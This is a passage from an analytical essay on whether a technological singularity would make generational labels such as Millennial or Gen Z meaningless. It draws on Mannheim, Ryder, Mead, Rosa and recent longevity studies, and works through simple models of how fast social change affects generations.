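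Daniel Cox, who studies American public opinion, replied to the critics in the Survey Center on American Life's *Are Generational Labels Meaningless?* (2023). He argued that decades are just as arbitrary as Pew's bands, and that shared definitions at least let people compare studies. He added that careless researchers would go on using the labels even if careful ones dropped them. He also cited a 2023 survey in which more than 60% of Americans correctly named their generation and a third said it was important to their identity.

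I think Cox is right that a common standard has some value, but it is useful for organizing information and doesn't show that people in the same category have much in common. His evidence on race is better because it compares generations at the same age. Only about half of Gen Z is white, compared with more than eight in ten Baby Boomers when they were that young. The difference is large, but it built up gradually and gives no reason to choose any particular cutoff.

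Cox also expects AI and self-driving cars to deepen the divisions between people who grew up before them and people who have always had them. This is the opposite of what the singularity argument implies, though both predictions could be true at different speeds of change.

The psychologist Jean Twenge has made the fullest case that technology creates generations. Twenge (2017) argues in *FAQ’s*, a page she has since updated, that technologies such as washing machines, medicine and smartphones shape generations more than major events do. Technology also works indirectly, by making people more individualistic and slowing down their lives. Today's teenagers drive, date and take jobs later, and young adults marry later. Twenge draws on 24 national surveys, most covering several decades, so she can compare generations at the same age.

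She concedes that any cutoff is arbitrary, but starts Gen Z in 1995, two years before Pew does, because she sees a clearer break between people born in the early 1990s and those born in the mid-1990s. Her main evidence is that depression among American teenagers began to rise around 2012, when more than half the population came to own a smartphone, and had doubled by 2019. She argues that the timing of other possible causes, such as the economy and fear of school shootings, doesn't fit.

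Comparing people at the same age removes the age effect, but it doesn't separate period effects from cohort effects. Teenagers in 2019 differed from teenagers in 2009 in both when they were born and the year they were living through. A change would count as a cohort effect only if it were greater for people who were young at the time and stayed with them as they aged. The National Academies committee saw no evidence that any new technology changes one cohort more than it changes society as a whole. Twenge's figures on depression are a serious challenge to that view, since a new generation would first appear as a sudden change among teenagers. But nobody can be sure how much of the difference will last until those teenagers are well into middle age.

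### Birth cohorts without the labels

Some cohort differences are almost certainly real. The History News Network's *Time to Stop Talking about "Generations"* reports that 14% of Americans aged 14 to 17 were in school in 1910 and 73% in 1940. Few people go back to high school as adults, so the two groups probably differed in education for life. Growing older won't close the gap in military service among Baby Boomer men either, because they are all far past the usual age for enlisting. In both cases, something happened to people at an age when it could shape the rest of their lives, and people of other ages mostly missed it.

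Cohen accepts all this and wants more research on birth cohorts, but he objects to using the same bands for every subject. He doubts that any fixed set of birth years could fit social attitudes, family behaviour and economic position at once. The evidence so far supports him, because the large differences fall at different birth years for different subjects. Military service divides the Baby Boomers, while reports of childhood adversity hardly change between the youngest Boomers and the oldest members of Generation X.

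Birth cohorts remain a useful research tool, while the popular labels are at best a rough shorthand. Social science would lose little if a singularity made "Millennial" meaningless, but it would lose much more if researchers could no longer infer anything from a person's year of birth about the world they grew up in.

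## What speed of change do generations need in order to form?

Social generations seem to form only when change is neither too slow nor too fast. Karl Mannheim argued this in a 1928 essay that many studies of generations still build on. There is fairly good evidence that change can be too slow, but much less that it can be too fast.

### How a generation forms

Mannheim's *The Problem of Generations* (1928, English version 1952) compares a generation to a social class. A factory worker belongs to the working class because of his position in the economy, whether or not he knows it. Similarly, people born around the same time in the same society share a position in history, which Mannheim called their location. It limits what they can experience and inclines them towards certain ways of thinking. Being alive at the same time isn't enough to share a location. Young people in Germany and China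 in 1800 didn't share one, because they weren't living through the same events.

The same events affect older and younger people differently. Mannheim explained this by the order of experiences. Early impressions form a view of the world that seems natural, and people understand later experiences as confirming or contradicting it. Even someone who spends his life rejecting the beliefs of his youth remains under their influence, since they determine what he argues against.

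Children absorb most of this view without noticing. Mannheim thought people began to question things for themselves at about 17, sometimes a little earlier or later. He found it harder to say when the basic view stops forming. He suggested using the age at which a person's speech stops changing as an outward sign. The linguist Antoine Meillet had put that age at 25.

A shared location makes a generation possible but doesn't create one. Around 1800, young peasants in remote parts of Prussia were the same age as young people in the towns, but the upheavals of the time hardly affected them, so Mannheim didn't count them as members of the same actual generation. Then the wars against Napoleon stirred up nearly every class, and the peasants' sons became part of that generation.

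The members of an actual generation needn't agree. Some young Germans of the Napoleonic period became romantic conservatives and others became rationalist liberals. Mannheim called these groups rival units of one generation because they responded to the same problems and defined themselves against each other. A unit starts among people who know one another. The basic ideas of modern German conservatism, for example, came from a single association, the Christlich-deutsche Tischgesellschaft, and many people who had never met its members later adopted them.

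Mannheim's generations are quite unlike the stereotypes in the dispute over today's labels. A poll showing that young people are bitterly divided would not contradict his theory. But this makes the theory hard to test, because both agreement and disagreement can count as signs of a generation.

### Too slow, fast enough and too fast

Mannheim argued that whether an age group develops its own outlook depends on society rather than biology. He therefore rejected the view, held by several of his predecessors, that new generations appear at regular intervals, often of thirty years. A new outlook might appear every year, every thirty years or every hundred, or at irregular intervals.

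In a peasant community that hardly changes, each age group differs so little from the one before that nobody notices a break. People adjust their habits bit by bit, mostly without realising it. The young still differ from the old, but only in the ways they always have.

When change is faster, these small adjustments are not enough. People have to alter basic attitudes quickly, and an age group's new experiences form a distinct outlook. Mannheim called this outlook an "entelechy", a term the art historian Wilhelm Pinder had used for a generation's inner aim. The faster society changes, the more likely an age group is to develop one.

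Up to a point, faster change produces more generations. But Mannheim wrote that it was "conceivable" that if change came too fast, the outlooks of new generations might destroy one another before they had fully formed. Age groups with slightly different experiences would follow so closely on one another that none could develop its own outlook. Such a group would tend to attach itself to an older generation that already had a clear outlook, or to a younger one that was able to develop one, and its own impulses would stay hidden.

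Earlier in the essay, Mannheim described a related way in which faster change blurs generations. Young people find smaller and smaller differences significant, so more intermediate outlooks appear between the oldest and the newest. Older people also become more open to influence from the young, which narrows the gap further.

Mannheim's remark about too fast a tempo comes close to the claim that a singularity would undo generations, but he only called the outcome conceivable and didn't say how fast is too fast. He said anyone who looked closely at his own time could see such crowded age groups, but he didn't name any. In the same essay, he used the German youth movement of those years as an example of a generation that was fully aware of itself, so even if Germany in the 1920s was changing too fast for some age groups to become generations, at least one did.

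Observers also kept finding new generations in Germany after that. Jaeger (1985) recalls in *Generations in History* that the sociologist Helmut Schelsky described the young people of the first post-war decade as cautious and conforming. By the late 1960s, students were in revolt and no longer fitted that description.

Mannheim's mechanism is still plausible. An outlook has to develop among people who know one another and then spread to strangers who recognise their own experience in it. If conditions change again before it spreads, the strangers' experience will be different and the outlook will mean little to them. This is a reason to expect an upper limit on how fast conditions can change while generations still form, but the limit may not be fixed. Ideas that once took months to reach another town now take seconds, so an outlook might form and spread much faster than it could in 1928.

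### Speed or upheaval?

The historian Jaeger agreed with Mannheim that experiences in adolescence can shape people for life. But he thought "entelechy" explained very little, and complained that Mannheim never properly showed how people born in successive years come together in distinct groups. Jaeger concluded that generational breaks across a whole society apparently happen only after decisive events, such as wars, revolutions and severe economic crises. Generations are easier to find in small groups with something in common. For instance, the leading German expressionist writers were all born between the late 1870s and the early 1890s, according to a study by Fritz Redlich that Jaeger cites.

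If Jaeger is right, interruptions matter more than speed in forming generations. Very fast but steady change might produce only a gradual drift from one birth year to the next, with no boundary between generations, while a single war could produce a sharply defined generation in a society that otherwise hardly changed.

Some of Jaeger's own evidence suggests that speed matters too. Greek and Roman historians lived through plenty of upheaval, but as far as anyone knows they didn't connect the succession of generations with social change. Strong interest in this connection appeared only in the early nineteenth century, and Jaeger thought accelerating change might be the reason. In 1811 Goethe wrote that anyone born ten years earlier or later might have been a completely different person. This evidence fits Mannheim's idea that social generations are rare when everyday life changes slowly, though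 ancient societies may have had social generations that their historians overlooked.

Even a great upheaval may not change people's outlook. Jaeger argued that four years of war could not undo the effect of four decades of peace and growing prosperity on the Germans of 1918, which was partly why their revolution was so half-hearted. Many of these people were already 30 or 40 when the war began, so Mannheim would also have expected their outlook to survive it. The example therefore may not show that long exposure matters more than dramatic events. The war strongly affected younger Germans, but it divided them politically instead of giving them common answers.

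### How societies change as people are replaced

Writers before Mannheim had asked whether generations cause change as well as result from it. The French philosopher Auguste Comte thought that shorter lives would speed up progress, because old people would have less time to hold it back. Mannheim disagreed, arguing that new generations arrive at a constant rate and so can't explain why change is faster at some times than at others.

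The demographer Norman Ryder treated the replacement of people more carefully in a 1965 paper, which Fosse (2023) calls the most cited work on cohorts. *The Cohort as a Concept in the Study of Social Change* (Ryder, 1985), a reprint of that paper, describes a "demographic metabolism" by which a society outlives all its members. Every year a new birth cohort arrives while members of older cohorts die. The newcomers may threaten a society's stability, but they also give it a chance to change. A society can be transformed this way even if none of its members change their minds.

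A simple example shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose that the same number of people are born each year, everyone lives to 80, and adults are people aged 20 to 79. The adult population then spans sixty birth years, one of which is replaced each year. At first, 20% of adults of every age support some reform. After that, 80% of new 20-year-olds support it each year, and nobody changes their mind.

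| Years since the new attitude appeared | Share of adults replaced | Support for the reform |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 20% |
| 10 | one sixth | 30% |
| 30 | half | 50% |
| 60 | all | 80% |

Support rises by one percentage point a year. If a pollster found that it had risen by 40 points in ten years, replacement could account for at most 10 to 14 of those points, even if every new adult supported the reform. The rest would have to come from adults who changed their minds. (The higher figure is one sixth of the 80 points between 20% and 100%, rounded up from 13.3.)

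Very fast change therefore can't come mainly from new cohorts replacing old ones, at least while people live as long as they do now. Most of it has to happen to people who are already adults. If this change affected all ages equally, it would be a period effect, but it could still affect the young most. Ryder's account also needs only birth cohorts, not social generations. He preferred the word "cohort" and thought "generation" should refer only to parents and children.

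### Immigrants in time

The anthropologist Margaret Mead thought that fast change altered who learns from whom. Her book *Culture and Commitment* came out in 1970, and The Spectator's *Immigrants in time* (1970), a review of it, sets out her three kinds of culture:

- In a **postfigurative** culture, children learn mainly from their elders. A boy can look at his grandfather and see roughly what his own life will be.
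- In a **cofigurative** culture, children and adults learn from people of their own age. This usually follows a break such as migration, a disaster that kills the old, or a new technology that makes their knowledge irrelevant. Young immigrants can't copy their grandfathers, but they can copy other immigrants who have done well.
- In a **prefigurative** culture, adults also learn from their children, because nobody's past is a good guide to the future.

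Mead believed that the world had just entered the prefigurative stage. She described everyone who had grown up before the Second World War as an immigrant in time, living in a new world without having left home. She argued that parents could no longer understand the young by remembering their own youth. She thought this worldwide change had no precedent in history.

Mannheim had noticed that pupils educate their teachers and that older people learn more from the young when society changes faster. But Mead thought fast change made the boundary between generations sharper than ever. She wrote of her own generation that "we have no descendants, as our children have no forebears". She was describing a single great break between the 1940s and the 1960s, with older people on one side and their children on the other.

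If breaks of that size kept coming, the children would soon become immigrants in time as well. People of 25 might learn little about people of 18 by recalling their own youth. Mead's comparison with immigrants suggests two possible outcomes but doesn't show which is more likely. People who go through the same break might stay close because they remember the same earlier world, as immigrants remember the old country. Or people of all ages might have to learn the new conditions together and come to have more in common.

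### Rosa's three speeds of change

The German sociologist Hartmut Rosa argues in *Terrorists and high-speed surfers* (2011) that social change has sped up from an inter-generational pace, at which it takes several generations, to a generational pace and then to an intra-generational one, at which basic conditions change several times within one adult life.

Rosa judges the pace of change by family and work, because a society reproduces itself and makes what it needs through these institutions. Bart Zantvoort, a philosopher who has written an introduction to Rosa's ideas, adds approximate dates.

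| | Inter-generational | Generational | Intra-generational |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | Until about 1800 | About 1800 to 1970 | Since about 1970 |
| Family | The same structure lasts for centuries | Each couple founds a family that lasts as long as they do | Divorce and remarriage are common, so a family often lasts for less than a lifetime |
| Work | A son takes over his father's occupation | People choose an occupation once, for life | People change jobs and occupations several times |
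| View of history | The past is a good guide to the future | History is moving in a direction | Everything keeps changing, but without a direction |

Rosa dates the last change in people's view of history somewhat later than Zantvoort's table heading suggests. Rosa thinks the new view became dominant only after 1989, with the end of the Cold War and the spread of the internet.

Rosa puts the boundary between the inter-generational and generational paces at 80 to 100 years, which is about as far back as the three or four generations alive at any time can remember between them. If basic conditions take longer than that to change, nobody alive can compare the old ones with the new from experience, and people assume that life has always been much the same. If conditions change faster, grandparents can see that their grandchildren's lives will differ from their own. Rosa connects this with the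 historian Reinhart Koselleck's finding that, between about 1750 and 1830, Europeans began to think of history as moving forward.

The intra-generational pace has a less exact boundary. A society reaches it when basic conditions are unstable even within the life of one generation. People then stop treating their job, marriage or politics as permanent facts about themselves. In Rosa's example, someone sees themselves as working as a baker for now rather than as being a baker.

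Rosa and Jaeger disagree about what sort of change matters. Rosa's thresholds concern change that a society regularly produces by itself, such as new technology, and he treats war and drought as outside events. Jaeger counts wars among the main causes of generational breaks. A long peace with rapid technical progress would be a good test of the two views, since Rosa would expect age groups to grow further apart and Jaeger would expect little more than gradual change.

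### How strong is Rosa's evidence?

Rosa admits that measuring the speed of social change "remains an unresolved challenge". He explains in *What Is Social Acceleration?*, a chapter of his 2013 book *Social Acceleration*, that sociologists don't agree on what counts as a basic change or how to measure its rate. The historian Peter Laslett distinguished nineteen kinds of social change that run at very different speeds, with politics among the fastest and social structure among the slowest, but he thought researchers still had to rely on impressions to judge whether change was accelerating.

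The spread of inventions seems to offer better numbers. Radio took 38 years to reach 50 million listeners, television took 13 to reach as many viewers, and the internet took about four to reach 50 million connections. The anthropologist Thomas Hylland Eriksen thought such figures proved beyond doubt that change had accelerated in the twentieth century. Rosa replies that they can't settle the question while nobody agrees on what social change is. The comparison also slightly exaggerates the acceleration, because 50 million people were a larger share of the world's population in radio's early days than in the 1990s.

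Rosa's own solution is to measure what he calls the contraction of the present. He defines "the present" as the period for which past experience is still a reliable guide to what to expect. If a skill, a rule of thumb or a career plan goes out of date sooner than it used to, the present has shrunk. The definition is sensible and fits the question about generations well, because an outlook formed at 20 is useful at 50 only if the present is long. But measurement is still a problem, because someone has to decide which expectations to track and when they have failed.

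He gives few figures for family and work in the 2011 essay. He mentions rising rates of divorce and remarriage without numbers. For work, he cites the sociologist Richard Sennett's observation that the average college-educated American worker changes jobs eleven times in forty years, or about once every three and a half years. He also quotes the economist Daniel Cohen, who contrasts Microsoft, where new employees have no idea where their careers will end, with Ford and Renault, where they could once be almost certain of staying.

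Sennett's figure can't show that work has become less stable, because it comes without an earlier figure for comparison. It also covers only Americans with a higher education. To test Rosa properly, researchers would have to measure how long people stay in their jobs and marriages, using the same method over many decades and in several countries. Repeated falls in both would support him, while long periods without a fall would count against him. He allows for waves and temporary reversals, so a short series couldn't refute him.

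Job changes and divorces show how often people move between positions, but they don't directly show how often the positions themselves change, which is what would make one generation's youth different from another's. An accountant can work for eleven firms that all do accounting in much the same way. If every generation divorces at the same high rate, family life is unstable for individuals but society isn't changing. Rosa says that his scheme is simplified and describes ideal types, so it works better as a set of questions than as a history of the past three centuries.

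Even if Rosa is right about the present pace of change, it may be slow enough for generations to form. Suppose an outlook forms between 17, when Mannheim says independent judgment begins, and 25, the age he took from Meillet. Suppose also that basic conditions change all at once, at regular intervals.

| Years between basic changes | Changes in 60 years of adult life | People who meet no basic change between 17 and 25 |
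|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 or 1 | 92% |
| 30 | 2 | 73% |
| 15 | 4 | 47% |
| 8 | 7 or 8 | none |
| 4 | 15 | none |

The last column is 1 − 8/*T*, where *T* is the number of years between changes, and it falls to zero when *T* reaches eight. Real changes are less regular and affect some people years before others, so these numbers are only a rough guide. With a basic change every fifteen years, someone would live through four of them as an adult, which is an intra-generational pace. Yet nearly half of all people would still spend their whole formative period under one set of conditions. If early impressions are as lasting as Mannheim thought, such a society could have more generations than one that changed every thirty years. Mannheim's crowding would become a serious problem only when the intervals were close to the length of the formative years.

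## Why would a singularity make generational categories stop being useful?

Social generations could still form in a society whose basic conditions changed every fifteen years. Writers on the singularity expect much faster change than that, and the case that it would make generational categories useless has four steps:

1. A generational label is useful only if it predicts something about people that their age and the date, taken separately, do not.
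2. It can do this only if people in one band of birth years grew up in similar conditions compared with people in other bands, if the conditions of youth leave a lasting mark, and if new birth cohorts keep taking the place of old ones.
3. A singularity would end at least one of these conditions.
4. So after a singularity, generational labels would not be useful.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true, so the dispute is about steps 2 and 3. Step 3 could come true in three ways. The world might change enormously within a single band of birth years, adults of every age might have to learn it afresh, or people might live so long that new generations hardly replaced old ones. The second and third conflict, because longer lives would hold back new outlooks only if old people kept the outlook of their youth, and constant relearning would mean that they didn't.

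### When the world changes within one band of birth years

The following simple model is only an illustration of how the speed of social change affects generational labels. Four labels cover 64 birth years, sixteen years each, and births are spread evenly. Each person's outlook is a single number, the state of society when they reached a fixed age in youth, so people born on the same day have the same outlook. The share of the variation in outlook that the labels explain is the variance of the four generations' average outlooks divided by the variance of everyone's outlook.

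If society changes by the same amount every year, the label explains 15/16 of the variation, or about 94%. Each band covers a quarter of the range, and variance grows with the square of the range, so only a sixteenth of the variation remains inside the bands. If society changed ten times as fast, the differences within bands and between them would both be ten times as large, so the label would still explain the same share.

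Acceleration does make a difference:

| Time in which the rate of change doubles | Share of variation the label explains |
|---|---|
| Never (steady change) | 94% |
| 20 years | 91% |
| 10 years | 84% |
| 5 years | 64% |
| 2 years | 29% |
| 1 year | 14% |

For a doubling time of *d* years, with *k* = (ln 2)/*d*, the share is (4 tanh 8*k* coth 32*k* − 1)/(32*k* coth 32*k* − 1), where tanh and coth are the hyperbolic tangent and cotangent.

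The generational label does worse because acceleration concentrates change in the most recent years. With a ten-year doubling time, 68% of the change over the 64 years falls in the youngest band and only 2% in the oldest. With a one-year doubling time, half of it falls in the final year. The three older bands are then nearly identical, while the youngest groups people who grew up in the old world with people who grew up in an entirely different one.

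Kurzweil's forecast of 20,000 years of progress in a century assumes that the rate of progress doubles every ten years. In this model, generational labels would still work well at that pace. Kurzweil did think the doubling time was falling, but it would have to reach about three and a half years or shorter before the labels explained less than half of the variation.

Once the model includes differences between people born on the same day, faster change makes the labels more useful. Suppose that these personal differences have a standard deviation equal to 32 years of change at the old pace. At the old pace, the label explains 23% of the variation. It explains 54% if society changes twice as fast and 91% if it changes ten times as fast, because the differences between bands grow while the personal differences stay the same. So a faster but steady pace would make generations easier to see,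 which is roughly what Daniel Cox expects AI to do.

Assuming that an outlook forms over several years instead of at one moment doesn't make generational labels more useful either. If a quantity doubles every year, its eight-year moving average also doubles every year, so the percentages in the table stay the same.

Generational labels could stay useful if people respond to proportional rather than absolute change. In the model, a rise from 10 to 20 is ten times as important as a rise from 1 to 2, but in proportional terms both are doublings and matter equally. Exponential growth then becomes a straight line, and the label again explains 94% of the variation, whether the doubling time is ten years or one. The label would still explain less under hyperbolic growth, because the doubling time keeps shrinking. If the youngest band reached the formative age in the last sixteen years before the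 formula reaches infinity, the label would explain about 74% of the variation in proportional terms and practically none in absolute terms.

Nobody knows which measure better reflects how upbringing shapes people. Kurzweil's example of the Arpanet favours the absolute one, since the same doubling had much larger effects when the network was big. But people may stop noticing differences beyond some point. A teenager might not be able to tell a machine a thousand times cleverer than any person from one a million times cleverer, and growing up with either might have much the same effect. So acceleration within a band makes the labels useless only if it is very steep and people continue to feel its full extent.

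### When adults have to learn the world again

Mannheim saw the arrival of a new generation as one case of what he called "fresh contact". People who meet a culture for the first time have a different distance from it than people who have always lived in it, so they pick out different things and use them differently. Young people make fresh contact when they grow up. So do peasants who move to town, emigrants and people who rise into a higher class, and Mannheim thought fresh contact visibly changed both what these people experienced and how they related to it.

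If a singularity changed basic conditions every few years, every adult would repeatedly be in the emigrant's position. Mannheim thought that, leaving the body aside, people were old mainly because they lived within a framework of usable past experience, where every new experience already had its place. Young people have no such framework, so in his view they carry lighter "ballast" in a changing world. If past experience stopped being usable, a seventy-year-old would no longer be old in this sense and would face the new conditions on much more equal terms with a seventeen-year-old.

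Rosa's claim that people no longer treat their jobs, marriages or politics as permanent supports the same conclusion. He thinks that "performative" identities are replacing stable ones. If he is right, we can infer less and less about people at 50 from the outlook they formed at 20.

This route needs more than fast change, though. Suppose that a person's outlook is a weighted average of the state of society in their youth and its state today, and compare two imaginary societies that both change steadily:

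| | Slower society | Faster society |
|---|---|---|
| Change in society per year | 1 | 4 |
| Weight of youth in a person's outlook | 80% | 20% |
| Gap between people born 40 years apart | 32 | 32 |
| Change in each person's outlook over ten years | 2 | 32 |

The gap between old and young is the weight of youth times the yearly change times forty, and the ten-year change is the remaining weight times the yearly change times ten. In the faster society, youth counts for only a quarter as much, but the old and the young grew up in conditions that differed four times as much, so a poll taken on a single day would show the same generation gap in both societies. The gap would shrink only if the weight of youth fell by a larger factor than the pace of change rose.

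In the faster society, everyone's outlook changes as much in ten years as it differs between people born forty years apart, so period effects outweigh cohort effects. Generational labels would still be useful for comparing people at any given time, but they would be useless for predicting what those people will think later, because a description of Millennials' views would be badly out of date after ten years.

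Mannheim gives reasons to doubt that experiences in youth would lose much of their influence. He observed that a child who moves to a new environment easily picks up new habits and even a new dialect, while an adult deliberately changes some ways of thinking and behaving but mostly keeps the basic attitudes he arrived with. He also thought that only the memories people acquire for themselves, not those they take from others, have real power over them. Adults who have to relearn how to work, shop and vote might therefore still judge everything by what they learned before they were 25. Generational differences in skills could easily disappear while differences in attitudes survive.

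He also noticed that when society changes quickly, the oldest people can become more adaptable in some respects than the generation just below them, which doesn't fit neatly with either view. Experience has made the oldest people's minds more flexible, while the middle generation can't yet give up its original approach. If that happened often, a person's generation would be a poor guide to whether they had adapted. All of this rests on observation and argument rather than measurement. Emigrants also usually enter a society that stays fairly stable while they learn it, and adults in a singularity would not have that stability.

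### A society without deaths

To work out what generations contribute to social life, Mannheim imagined a society where one generation lives forever and no other follows it. Real societies differ in five ways. New people keep arriving, and earlier ones keep disappearing. Each generation takes part in only a limited stretch of history. People who know the culture have to pass it on to people who don't, and this handover never stops.

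In the imagined society of immortals, a basic attitude would probably last for ever once people had adopted it. Upheavals could still give people fresh contact with their culture, but of a weaker kind, because the same minds would have to change. Mannheim thought this would be enough only if the immortals had perfectly elastic minds and could start again at any time, so they "would have to learn to forget". Mortal people don't need such elastic minds, because their children drop whatever is no longer useful.

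Members of a society of immortals would also interpret everything that happened to them in light of mankind's earliest experiences. In our society, parents may spend their lives fighting an opponent who doesn't exist for their children, but immortals would have no children to whom the old quarrel meant nothing. Mannheim thought this difference between generations was a large part of why history doesn't move in a straight line.

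The idea that death keeps society moving is older than Mannheim's essay. Comte thought that shorter lives would speed up progress and longer ones would slow it down. In his view, progress that was too slow would do harm, and progress that was too fast might make life shallow, since nobody would ever exhaust its possibilities. He thought that the actual human lifespan, with about thirty years to a generation, suited people's nature. Jaeger adds that Comte believed society progresses only because death keeps renewing it.

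On Comte's view, longer lives should slow change, which is a problem for anyone who expects a singularity to bring both much longer lives and faster change. The problem is less serious if machines do most of the research, since people can replace an outdated machine without waiting for anyone to die. But laws, customs and family life would still depend on people, a large majority of whom would have grown up long ago.

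The arithmetic shows how large this majority would be. Suppose that the number of births is the same every year and that everyone lives to the same age:

| Length of life | Share of population that came of age in the last 20 years | Sixteen-year bands alive at once |
|---|---|---|
| 80 years | 25% | 5 |
| 150 years | 13% | about 9 |
| 500 years | 4% | about 31 |

If people lived 150 years instead of 80, the newest cohorts would make up about half as large a share of the population. New attitudes would also spread much more slowly as one cohort replaced another. In the earlier example of a reform that 80% of each new cohort supports, replacing every adult would take 130 years instead of 60.

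A population would reach these end states slowly. If all deaths stopped today and births continued as before, the share of recent arrivals would fall from 25% to 20% in twenty years and to 13%, about half its current level, only after seventy. Ending births would work faster, since after 38 years nobody would have turned 18 in the previous twenty.

This route also exposes a weakness in step 2. Replacement makes generations important for social change, but generational labels can be useful without it. If people lived to 150, nine bands would be alive together instead of five, and a Millennial would still have grown up with the early internet. If early impressions last as Mannheim thought, the labels might have more differences to describe. Even his immortals would show only that a society can stop producing new generations. Existing generations would disappear only if their members also lost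 those early impressions, which returns to the relearning argument.

### Are lives becoming radically longer?

Kurzweil expected the singularity to transform the human life cycle, including death, and MacAskill and Moorhouse think healthy lives could become much longer. Recent trends in life expectancy don't point that way. For most of the twentieth century, life expectancy in developed countries rose by about three years per decade. According to Scientific American's *Human Longevity May Have Reached its Upper Limit*, a 2024 study by public health professor S. Jay Olshansky and colleagues examined death rates from 1990 to 2019 in the eight countries where people live longest, as well as the United States and Hong Kong. Gains in life expectancy had slowed everywhere except South Korea and Hong Kong. Even in Hong Kong, where people live longest, only 12.8% of girls and 4.4% of boys born in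 2019 can expect to reach 100.

Olshansky and his colleagues also calculated that if the old pace had continued, about 6% of Japanese women would live to 150, and around one in five would live past 120. Olshansky told Scientific American that he hoped readers would find this ridiculous.

The slowdown is partly mathematical. According to *Have We Maxed Out on Life Expectancy Gains?*, raising women's life expectancy from 88 to 89 would require cutting their death rates from all causes by about 20%. Reaching a life expectancy of 110 would require eliminating most of today's major causes of death. Saving a baby adds about eighty years to one life, but a 90-year-old who is cured of one disease often dies of another soon afterwards.

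Andrade, Camarda and Pifarré i Arolas (2025), in *Cohort mortality forecasts indicate signs of deceleration in life expectancy gains*, followed birth cohorts instead of calendar years, which is closer to the question about generations. Among 23 rich countries, life expectancy in the leading country rose by 0.46 years with each birth year from 1900 to 1938. If that had continued, people born in 1980 would live to 100 on average. But six forecasting methods put the gain at only 0.22 to 0.29 years for people born between 1939 and 2000, a slowdown of 37 to 52%, and none of these cohorts is forecast to live to 100 on average. In Switzerland, more than half of the slowdown comes from deaths before age five, which are already so rare that there is little left to gain. The slowdown is therefore unlikely to be just a forecasting error, and Andrade and colleagues still found a substantial one when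 they assumed that death rates would fall twice as fast as forecast.

In *Potential and challenges for sustainable progress in human longevity*, Bonnet, Alliger and colleagues (2026) studied life expectancy in 450 regions of Western Europe from 1992 to 2019. Average yearly gains roughly halved, from about 100 days to 55 for men and from 72 to 35 for women. They fell much less in the leading tenth of regions, where men still gained 77 days a year in the 2010s and women 44. Bonnet and colleagues take this as a sign that lives can keep getting longer. But at those rates, a century would add only about 21 years for men and 12 for women, which would leave lives far short of 150 years.

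Researchers who hope to slow ageing accept Olshansky's data but argue that it reveals little about treatments nobody has invented yet. Aubrey de Grey, who heads the LEV Foundation, told *Have We Maxed Out on Life Expectancy Gains?* that the study gives no basis for calling breakthroughs against ageing "implausible", as its title seems to. De Grey (2004), *Escape Velocity*, argued that modest success in extending life could lead to advances far beyond what scientists expected. The biologist Steven Austad, who bet Olshansky in 2000 that someone then alive would reach 150, said the study didn't affect the bet because both men had always agreed that reaching 150 would take a breakthrough. An interview in Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Life expectancy may be reaching upper limits for now* also makes the point that past data reveals little about future treatments, and Olshansky and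 his colleagues themselves wrote that the limits they found "are not brick walls".

De Grey and Austad are right that past death rates can't rule out a new kind of medicine. But those rates don't support the forecast of radically longer lives either, so the forecast depends entirely on a breakthrough. Faster research of the ordinary kind wouldn't be enough. If AI fit a century of medical progress into a decade, and each year's worth of progress did as much as it did in the twentieth century, people would gain about thirty years of life and live to about 115, not 150. For longer lives to undo generational categories, AI would therefore have to speed up medicine and also achieve something medicine has not yet begun to do.

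### The sharpest generational divide ever

A singularity could also create a generation instead of ending generations. If it came as a sudden break and conditions then settled down, people who had already formed their outlook would remember a world where humans did the important thinking, and people who grew up afterwards would not. That divide might be deeper than any between Baby Boomers and Millennials.

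Mannheim recounts a thought experiment in which the philosopher David Hume imagined human generations succeeding one another like butterflies, with all the old disappearing at once and all the new being born together. Each generation could then choose its own form of government without regard to its ancestors. Hume's point was that real generations overlap, so they need continuity. A sudden singularity could come close to Hume's case, even though generations would still overlap, by making the experience of the old irrelevant to the young all at once.

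This possibility fits one of two old theories about what makes a generation, which Jaeger calls the pulse-rate and imprint hypotheses. Supporters of the pulse-rate hypothesis believed that generations follow one another at regular intervals of fifteen or thirty years, for biological reasons. The historian Ottokar Lorenz gave every century exactly three generations, a scheme Jaeger considers completely arbitrary. Supporters of the imprint hypothesis believed that events lastingly shape whoever is young at the time, so generations appear at irregular intervals. Wilhelm Dilthey came to this view after noticing that many leading German Romantics were born within a few years of one another, around 1770. He thought that even strong, opposing impressions later in life could hardly undo those of adolescence.

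Bands of equal length resemble those of the pulse-rate hypothesis, although Pew never claimed that biology produces them. A sudden singularity would undermine such bands and support the imprint hypothesis instead. If society in the four-band model changes only once, at a single moment, the labels explain all of the variation when that moment falls exactly between two bands, 73% when it falls in the middle of the third band, and only 43% when it falls in the middle of the youngest. Dividing people into those formed before the change and those formed after it would explain 100% in every case. The existing labels might well become useless, but only because a better generational category had replaced them.

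This is a serious objection to the conclusion in step 4. It is strongest against the most dramatic accounts of the singularity, because an abrupt break like Vinge's would divide people formed before it from people formed after it. The divide would also last, and longer lives, which were supposed to undermine generations, would prolong it. If people's outlooks are settled by 25, the last people formed before the break would die about 55 years later if lives lasted 80 years, and about 125 years later if they lasted 150.

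Still, the new divide depends on change levelling off soon after the break. If change kept speeding up, people who grew up five years after the break might have little in common with people who grew up fifteen years after it. "Formed after the singularity" would then be as crude a label as Gen Z, which would support the original argument. The divide also depends on older people not adapting. If a person of 60 could learn the new world as thoroughly as a child, the divide would fade within a few years. And the break would have to reach most people at about the same time, or people of the same age would fall on both sides of it.

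### Shorter bands, and the effects of age

If sixteen years is too long for a band, it seems simple to make the bands shorter. This works well when acceleration is moderate. With a ten-year doubling time, eight-year bands explain 96% of the variation in the model, slightly more than sixteen-year bands do under steady change. With a one-year doubling time, it takes much more:

| Length of each band | Share explained when the rate of change doubles every year |
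|---|---|
| 16 years | 14% |
| 8 years | 33% |
| 4 years | 62% |
| 2 years | 86% |
| 1 year | 96% |

By then there are 64 labels, one for each year of birth. Cohen has long recommended using single birth years for research, but it would be hard to learn much about any one of them. A poll of 5,000 people would include 1,250 from each sixteen-year band but only about 78 from each birth year. A one-year group would also have little time to become a social generation, with an outlook its members know they share, before the next group grew up in a different world.

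Another solution is to let the bands vary in length so that each covers the same amount of change. With a one-year doubling time and four bands, the oldest band would cover 62 birth years, and the other three would split the last two years between them. These bands would mainly separate the few youngest people from almost everyone else, so they would not be a useful set of generations.

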